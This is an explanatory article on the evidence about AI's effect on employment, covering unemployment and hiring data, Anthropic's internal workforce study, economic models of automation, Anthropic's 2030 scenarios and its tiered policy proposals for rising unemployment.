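Suppose a bank usually hires ten graduate analysts a year to replace people who leave. This year it hires five and lays off nobody. Of the five graduates who miss out, one takes a job in a shop, one stays in a part-time job, one starts a master's degree and two keep looking. The bank has halved its graduate hiring, but only two more people are unemployed.

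Those two may not be counted as unemployed analysts either. The survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so people who have never had a job aren't assigned an occupation. They count towards national unemployment, but not towards the exposed group in Massenkoff and McCrory's comparison. Flat unemployment in exposed jobs is therefore good evidence against mass layoffs, but much weaker evidence that graduates are doing fine.

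This fits the sequence Axios described, in which weak hiring comes before layoffs. But the data can't show that layoffs will follow, because companies also hire less during ordinary, temporary slowdowns.

### Does Anthropic's own economist contradict Amodei?

In a July 2026 essay that drew together 18 months of Anthropic's economic research, McCrory found no significant effect of AI on the US labour market so far. Lichtenberg reported that job openings roughly matched the number of unemployed people, and that employment among people of prime working age was near its highest level in decades. With newer data, McCrory still found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks Claude often automates, but he acknowledged that hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI had weakened.

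This evidence is consistent with what Amodei said in January, when he agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. But it counts against the early end of his forecast, because unemployment was still only 4.2% in June.

McCrory also wrote that he did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher in a year's time, "at least not because of AI". That forecast runs to mid-2027, almost three years before the end of Amodei's original window, so both men could still be right.

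Amodei and McCrory disagree more about what kind of technology AI is. Amodei calls it a general substitute for human labour, while McCrory describes it as "skill-biased" and "labor-augmenting", meaning that it makes workers more productive and helps skilled people most. McCrory pointed out that there is no O*NET occupation in which Claude handles every task, and that people with more expertise get better results from it. This is good evidence about today's models, but data from 2026 can't refute Amodei's argument that AI companies will keep finding and filling the gaps.

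Lichtenberg argued that if AI were replacing entry-level consultants, lawyers and analysts at the pace Amodei described, McCrory's figures should already show it. That would be true of layoffs, but if companies are instead not hiring the next group of graduates, much of the effect could be missing from the unemployment figures.

### What is happening inside companies?

Anthropic has also studied its own workforce in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Junior employees' share of technical staff fell from 21% in early 2025 to 14%, and their share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Engineers' code submissions rose fivefold over six months.

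The number of junior staff may nevertheless have grown. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* says the company tripled in size in a year and that its technical workforce was still growing. If technical staff also tripled, every 100 would have become 300, and the number of juniors would have gone from 21 to 42. A company can add juniors while their share falls only if its workforce is growing.

There is some direct evidence that AI was responsible. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had reduced hiring because of AI, Wallstreetcn reports, though most of the managers did not say this. Junior staff numbers also grew more slowly in roles with more complex Claude use. This comparison helps separate AI's effect from many other explanations, such as Anthropic's growing ability to attract experienced applicants,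 which should affect most technical roles.

Hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and autonomy than on technical expertise. Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer, called the drop in junior hiring "both unsurprising and depressing". In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) points out that junior engineers usually carry out well-defined tasks, which AI agents can increasingly do, but that they also later become senior engineers. A company can save money by letting others train its future staff, but that doesn't work if every company does it. He also noted that the study did not discuss whether keeping agents busy was important to the business.

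Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a "leading indicator" for the rest of the economy. It may be one for other software companies, but it is an unusual employer. It makes Claude, its staff feel pressure to use it for everything, and the company can move people into new roles because it is expanding. In the study, a product design team that used to write short pieces of website copy moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude after AI took over the writing. A shrinking insurance company would have fewer new roles for such a team.

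Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) looked at other employers, drawing on 66 interviews about 58 companies that use Claude. The people interviewed reported that layoffs were rare but that their companies were hiring less. Many of them got the most out of AI by reorganising roles and workplaces around it.

This fits the payroll data, and it helps to hear the same thing from companies that don't build AI. But these companies are all Claude customers, so we learn little from them about employers that use no AI, and people may be reluctant to tell a supplier about layoffs. We also can't tell from 66 interviews how many jobs are involved, and "reduced hiring" could mean anything from one unfilled vacancy to a cancelled graduate scheme.

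### How did the class of 2026 do?

The summer of 2026 should have been a good time to check whether AI was keeping many graduates out of work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined official survey data for June, July and August. They thought this might be the first year when workplace AI use was widespread enough to have detectable effects on graduates.

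Recent graduates' unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu also added people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed, which raised the graduates' rate by nearly 2 percentage points. Even on this wider measure, they found no statistically significant increase in 2026.

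This is a better test of graduate joblessness than the occupation figures, because it includes people who have never had a job and some who have stopped looking. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was linked to how easily people can do a job remotely. That might point to a cause other than AI, although much remote work is also computer work that AI does well.

The results don't necessarily conflict with the 19% gap. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now manages a shop has a job, so neither unemployment measure includes them. In the payroll data, the same person would appear in a less exposed occupation instead of an exposed one, which would widen the gap. AI could therefore be pushing graduates into work they didn't want, often at lower pay, without leaving many of them unemployed.

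## What do economists expect next, and what does Anthropic propose?

Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* reports that people who build AI expect it to eliminate many millions of jobs, while people who study labour markets don't. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says the disagreement is partly about how fast AI will improve, how easily companies will adopt it and how quickly new jobs will appear.

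Rob Atkinson of ITIF, a technology policy think tank, answered Amodei within days of the Axios interview. ITIF's *No, AI Robots Won't Take All Our Jobs* (2025) summarises his reply that Amodei should know better. People have adapted to earlier technologies, and in 2013 two Oxford researchers had already estimated that 47% of US jobs were at risk. That estimate is a good reason to distrust precise numbers, but it was the share of jobs that machines might be able to do, not a predicted unemployment rate. Amodei's argument also depends on AI being different from earlier technologies.

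Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT, was also sceptical when Business Insider asked him about the warning, according to MIT's *Nobel Prize-winning economist isn’t convinced by Anthropic CEO’s warning* (2026).

### The case for small effects

Acemoglu had already argued in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) that AI would do little for the economy as a whole. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the gain in productivity is the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average saving on those tasks. For example, if AI affected 5% of tasks and made them 13% cheaper, productivity would rise by about 0.65%. Acemoglu estimated a gain of at most 0.66% over ten years. The critique *Contra Acemoglu on AI* notes that this is only about 0.06% a year, far less than many other academic economists predict.

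The inputs are the weak point. Acemoglu took them from existing studies of which tasks AI could do and how much it saved. Models have improved greatly since then, so both inputs are likely to be higher now.

Small productivity gains also don't guarantee small job losses. If a company replaces a clerk who costs $4,000 a month with software that costs $3,900, it saves only $100 a month, but the clerk still loses their job.

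### Can the last human task save a job?

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, argue that exposure measures exaggerate job losses because they add up tasks as if each were separate. In many jobs, one badly done task ruins the rest. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, uses the example of a drummer who is "mostly on the beat". Economists describe such jobs with an O-ring model, named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

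Suppose an accountant spends half of each day preparing accounts and half advising clients. The quality of each task, from 0 to 1, equals the share of the day spent on it, so each has a quality of 0.5. The value of the day's work is the product of the two qualities, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If software prepares the accounts at a quality of 0.8, the accountant can spend all day on advice, at a quality of 1, and the total rises to 0.8. If the software's quality were only 0.2, the total would fall to 0.2, and the firm would be better off without it.

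To replace the accountant completely, the software would have to match the advice of someone who gives advice all day. The accountant's advice has also become more valuable, so pay could rise. But one accountant now produces as much as three did before, so the firm will keep all three only if its clients want three times as much work.

The remaining human task may not be safe either. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a series of steps, in which AI can do several neighbouring steps in one go. A firm might then give AI a step that people do better, because interrupting the AI to involve a person would cost more than it gained.

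In October 2026, Harvard economist Jason Furman said he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose today's AI systems over 20 economists from the Council of Economic Advisers. He used to chair the council, which advises the US president. *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) reported that other policy veterans warned against relying too much on AI.

In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimated that about ten people with AI could do most of what the council's staff of about 35 did when he ran it. AI could also do 95% of his own junior job there in the 1990s, which was mostly analysis and drafting. The other 5% included errands, such as getting the economist Joseph Stiglitz a new tie.

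Furman argues that AI could not do the chair's job because the job consists mostly of meetings, speeches and testimony to Congress. He attributes this to the mix of tasks rather than seniority. Junior staff at the National Economic Council, who run meetings and build coalitions, are probably safer than some senior economists at his old office.

Furman is judging one unusual office, and he distinguishes repeating its past work from deciding what it should do in future. Still, his example shows a limit of the O-ring argument. The tasks left for people have to be valuable enough to justify a job, and fetching ties would not justify hiring an economist.

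### How much more work would people want?

Whether the accounting firm keeps its staff depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, which measures how strongly demand responds to price. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 1% price cut raises demand by about 0.5%.

If AI cuts both the labour needed for each set of accounts and its price to a tenth, demand grows by a factor of 10^e, where *e* is the elasticity. Employment changes by a factor of 10^(e−1), because each set needs a tenth of the labour.

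| Elasticity | Demand after the price cut | Employment after the price cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as high | 32% of the original level |
| 1 | 10 times as high | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as high | 3.2 times as high |

The Jevons argument therefore works for jobs only if the elasticity is above 1. Torsten Slok of Apollo calls this the "Jevons employment effect", and Lichtenberg gives the example of lawyers, who might get more work if legal services became cheaper.

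The assumption that price falls in step with labour is optimistic. If wages make up only half the price and other costs stay the same, the price falls to 55% of its old level, not 10%. Even at an elasticity of 1.5, demand then grows only about 2.5 times, and employment falls to about 25% of its old level. Companies might also keep some of the savings as profit, which would hold prices up further.

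The formula also gives only the end result. Suppose demand eventually grows 32-fold, but has only tripled by the time companies have adopted AI. Employment would first fall to 30% of its original level, and some of the people laid off might never return. Lichtenberg notes that cash machines did not eliminate bank tellers immediately, but teller employment fell sharply over two decades. The new jobs may also go to different people. For example, more demand for legal services doesn't help a junior lawyer whose document-review work has gone to AI.

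### When could wages collapse?

Higher demand can't save jobs if AI does all of the extra work. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) studied what happens to wages as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task humans can. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level keeps rising.

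Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, 100 workers and 300 machines, and a machine does as much as a worker on any task it can do. When machines can do 60 tasks, there are 5 machines for each of those tasks, but only 2.5 workers for each of the other 40. Workers are scarce, so wages are high. When machines can do 80 tasks, there are 3.75 machines for each of them and 5 workers for each of the remaining 20. Some workers now have to compete with machines, and everyone's wage falls to the cost of using a machine.

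The tipping point here is 75 tasks, well before full automation. It would be 90 tasks with 900 machines. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as depending on a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, such as machines and computers.

In their simulations, wages collapse as full automation approaches, whether that takes 20 years or five. But wages can rise forever if enough harder tasks always remain. A sudden burst of office automation can also push wages down until enough capital accumulates. People might choose to reserve some jobs for humans, such as priest and judge, and enough of these jobs could keep wages growing.

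Amodei believes AI companies will keep filling the gaps, which in effect assumes that the harder tasks will run out. But Korinek and Suh's basic model has no unemployment, so it supports his fear of very low pay more directly than his forecast of 10-20% unemployment.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Anton Korinek later became an economist at Anthropic, where he helped build a model that does include unemployment. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) divides workers into two groups. Cognitive workers, who have management, professional, sales and office jobs, make up 62% of employment. The other group is everyone else, from electricians to cooks, whose work AI does not directly affect. When AI displaces cognitive workers, many have to look for jobs in the other group, and unemployment rises while they search.

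The main inputs are how many tasks AI can do, how widely people use it, how much it raises productivity, how often it replaces people instead of helping them, and how many new tasks it creates. The model also needs assumptions about how easily people can change occupations. These are the main inputs and results for the start of 2030:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
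| Use of AI on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | over 100% |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Unemployment, all workers** | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| **Unemployment, cognitive workers** | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| **Cognitive jobs, change since mid-2026** | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
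| **Cognitive wages, compared with no AI** | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| **Other wages, compared with no AI** | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches Amodei's range of 10-20% unemployment, and its figure is near the bottom of that range. The model's starting values imply that people used AI for about 1.4% of all tasks in mid-2026, so in this scenario use would have to grow about 21-fold in less than four years. The economy would also be growing by 15% a year. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says this would probably require AI that recursively improves itself.

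The model does not separate junior from senior workers, so it can't be used to test the claim about entry-level jobs. The 21.5% fall in cognitive employment would equal half of all entry-level cognitive jobs only if every lost job were entry-level and entry-level jobs made up 43% of cognitive employment.

Unemployment also depends heavily on how quickly wages fall. In the extreme scenario, 24% of cognitive workers are unemployed if wages barely adjust. If wages adjust freely, only 2.6% are unemployed, but cognitive wages end up more than 42% lower than without AI. Amodei could therefore be right that AI will hurt office workers even if he is wrong about the unemployment rate.

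Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They leave out rapid progress in robotics and the possibility that people who lose their jobs spend less, causing further layoffs. Some outside reviewers questioned whether exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment. Others thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

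Anthropic also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 and ran their expectations through the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with unemployment of about 4.6%. About 10% of respondents had views in line with the extreme scenario.

The scenarios differ almost entirely after 2027, so low unemployment today is compatible with any of them. AI's abilities and adoption may provide earlier clues. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek said that the next year or two would show how fast both were advancing.

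In the extreme scenario, the country is much richer, but all of the extra income goes to owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, could restore cognitive workers' lost income. If AI is less productive, there could be much less to share. In one variant, GDP rises by 7.2%, but compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the gain.

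### The Economic Futures Program

Anthropic set up an Economic Advisory Council before Amodei's Axios interview. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Forms Council to Explore AI’s Economic Implications* reported its launch on 28 April 2025. The founding members included Oeindrila Dube of the University of Chicago and Tyler Cowen of George Mason University, according to Verdict. Korinek, also a member, told his business school, UVA Darden (2025), that he would guide research and give feedback on Anthropic's assessments of AI's economic impact. He now leads some of that work.

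Anthropic launched the separate Economic Futures Program on 27 June with three parts: research grants, forums for policy proposals, and more data from the Economic Index (Anthropic, 2025). It offered researchers grants of up to $50,000 each and research institutions free use of its models. Semafor reported that Anthropic planned 20 to 50 grants, or $2.5 million at most. Anthropic also invited people who wrote policy proposals to events in Washington and London, and later extended the grants to Britain and the EU.

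In July 2026 the programme shifted from many small grants to fewer, larger ones. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) commits $200 million, mainly to projects costing $5-30 million each, enough for roughly 7 to 40 of them. Anthropic had found it hard to manage many small grants and said the new fund would not directly support anything below $1 million.

The agenda describes what Anthropic wants to test but names no projects that the company has already funded. One idea is a "fire drill" in which a US state rapidly expands retraining schemes to see whether they would cope with mass job losses. Others include guaranteed jobs, long-term basic income, and apprenticeships for professions in which AI has taken over the junior work. Large experiments like these could answer questions that usage data can't, although the results may take years.

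### What would Anthropic have governments do?

In its Economic Policy Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed different responses for three levels of US unemployment:

| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, easier occupational licensing, training grants, and tax credits for companies that retain and redeploy staff |
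| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically, help for workers in the worst-hit industries, basic relief for people without benefits, and rules to slow displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, more public jobs in fields such as care and teaching, and possibly new taxes, a universal basic income or a public fund that owns stakes in AI |

The investment accounts could hold shares in AI companies, so people benefit if AI makes those companies more valuable. The accounts need to start early because they take years to grow, and Anthropic acknowledges that they would not help people who lose their jobs soon. Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paid job.

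The basic relief at 10% unemployment would also cover people entering the labour market who can't find work after searching for some time. This matters if Amodei is right about entry-level jobs, because graduates who have never worked generally can't claim unemployment benefits.

Anthropic would also support government rules and incentives to manage how quickly companies displace workers at that level. The rules would have to apply to every company, since a company that slowed down alone would lose business to its competitors. Korinek and Suh offer some theoretical support for this approach. They found that slower automation can bring workers significant gains on the way to AGI, though it also reduces output.

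Anthropic acknowledges that the evidence is mixed. Wage insurance appears to have increased employment in the United States, but studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Traditional government retraining has a mixed record, while shorter courses linked to particular employers have raised incomes significantly. Job-matching systems have had modest effects. Tax credits for retaining staff can preserve jobs in a crisis, but they can also prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud.

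Anthropic's proposals for dealing with record unemployment are its least developed. It lists possible taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use, but says it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies. Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment?* mocked the framework as "a concept of a plan" and questioned how the Trump administration would respond. It also reported that Anthropic had pledged $350 million to work on solutions. The criticism is fair for this top tier of proposals, but less so for the other two tiers, where many of the measures already exist in some form.

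Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues that AI's effects will be uneven and call for targeted, adaptive policies rather than sweeping intervention, though it does not address Anthropic directly. Anthropic proposes help for particular industries, but only once national unemployment is around 10%, and one industry could be in serious trouble long before then.

Anthropic's own model suggests that national unemployment is a poor trigger for government action. In the substantial scenario, cognitive employment falls by 3.9% and workers' share of national income drops by about four percentage points, yet unemployment is only 4.6%, below even the lowest tier. Anthropic says governments should also watch wages, underemployment and labour's share of income, but does not say how far any of these would have to move before governments should act.
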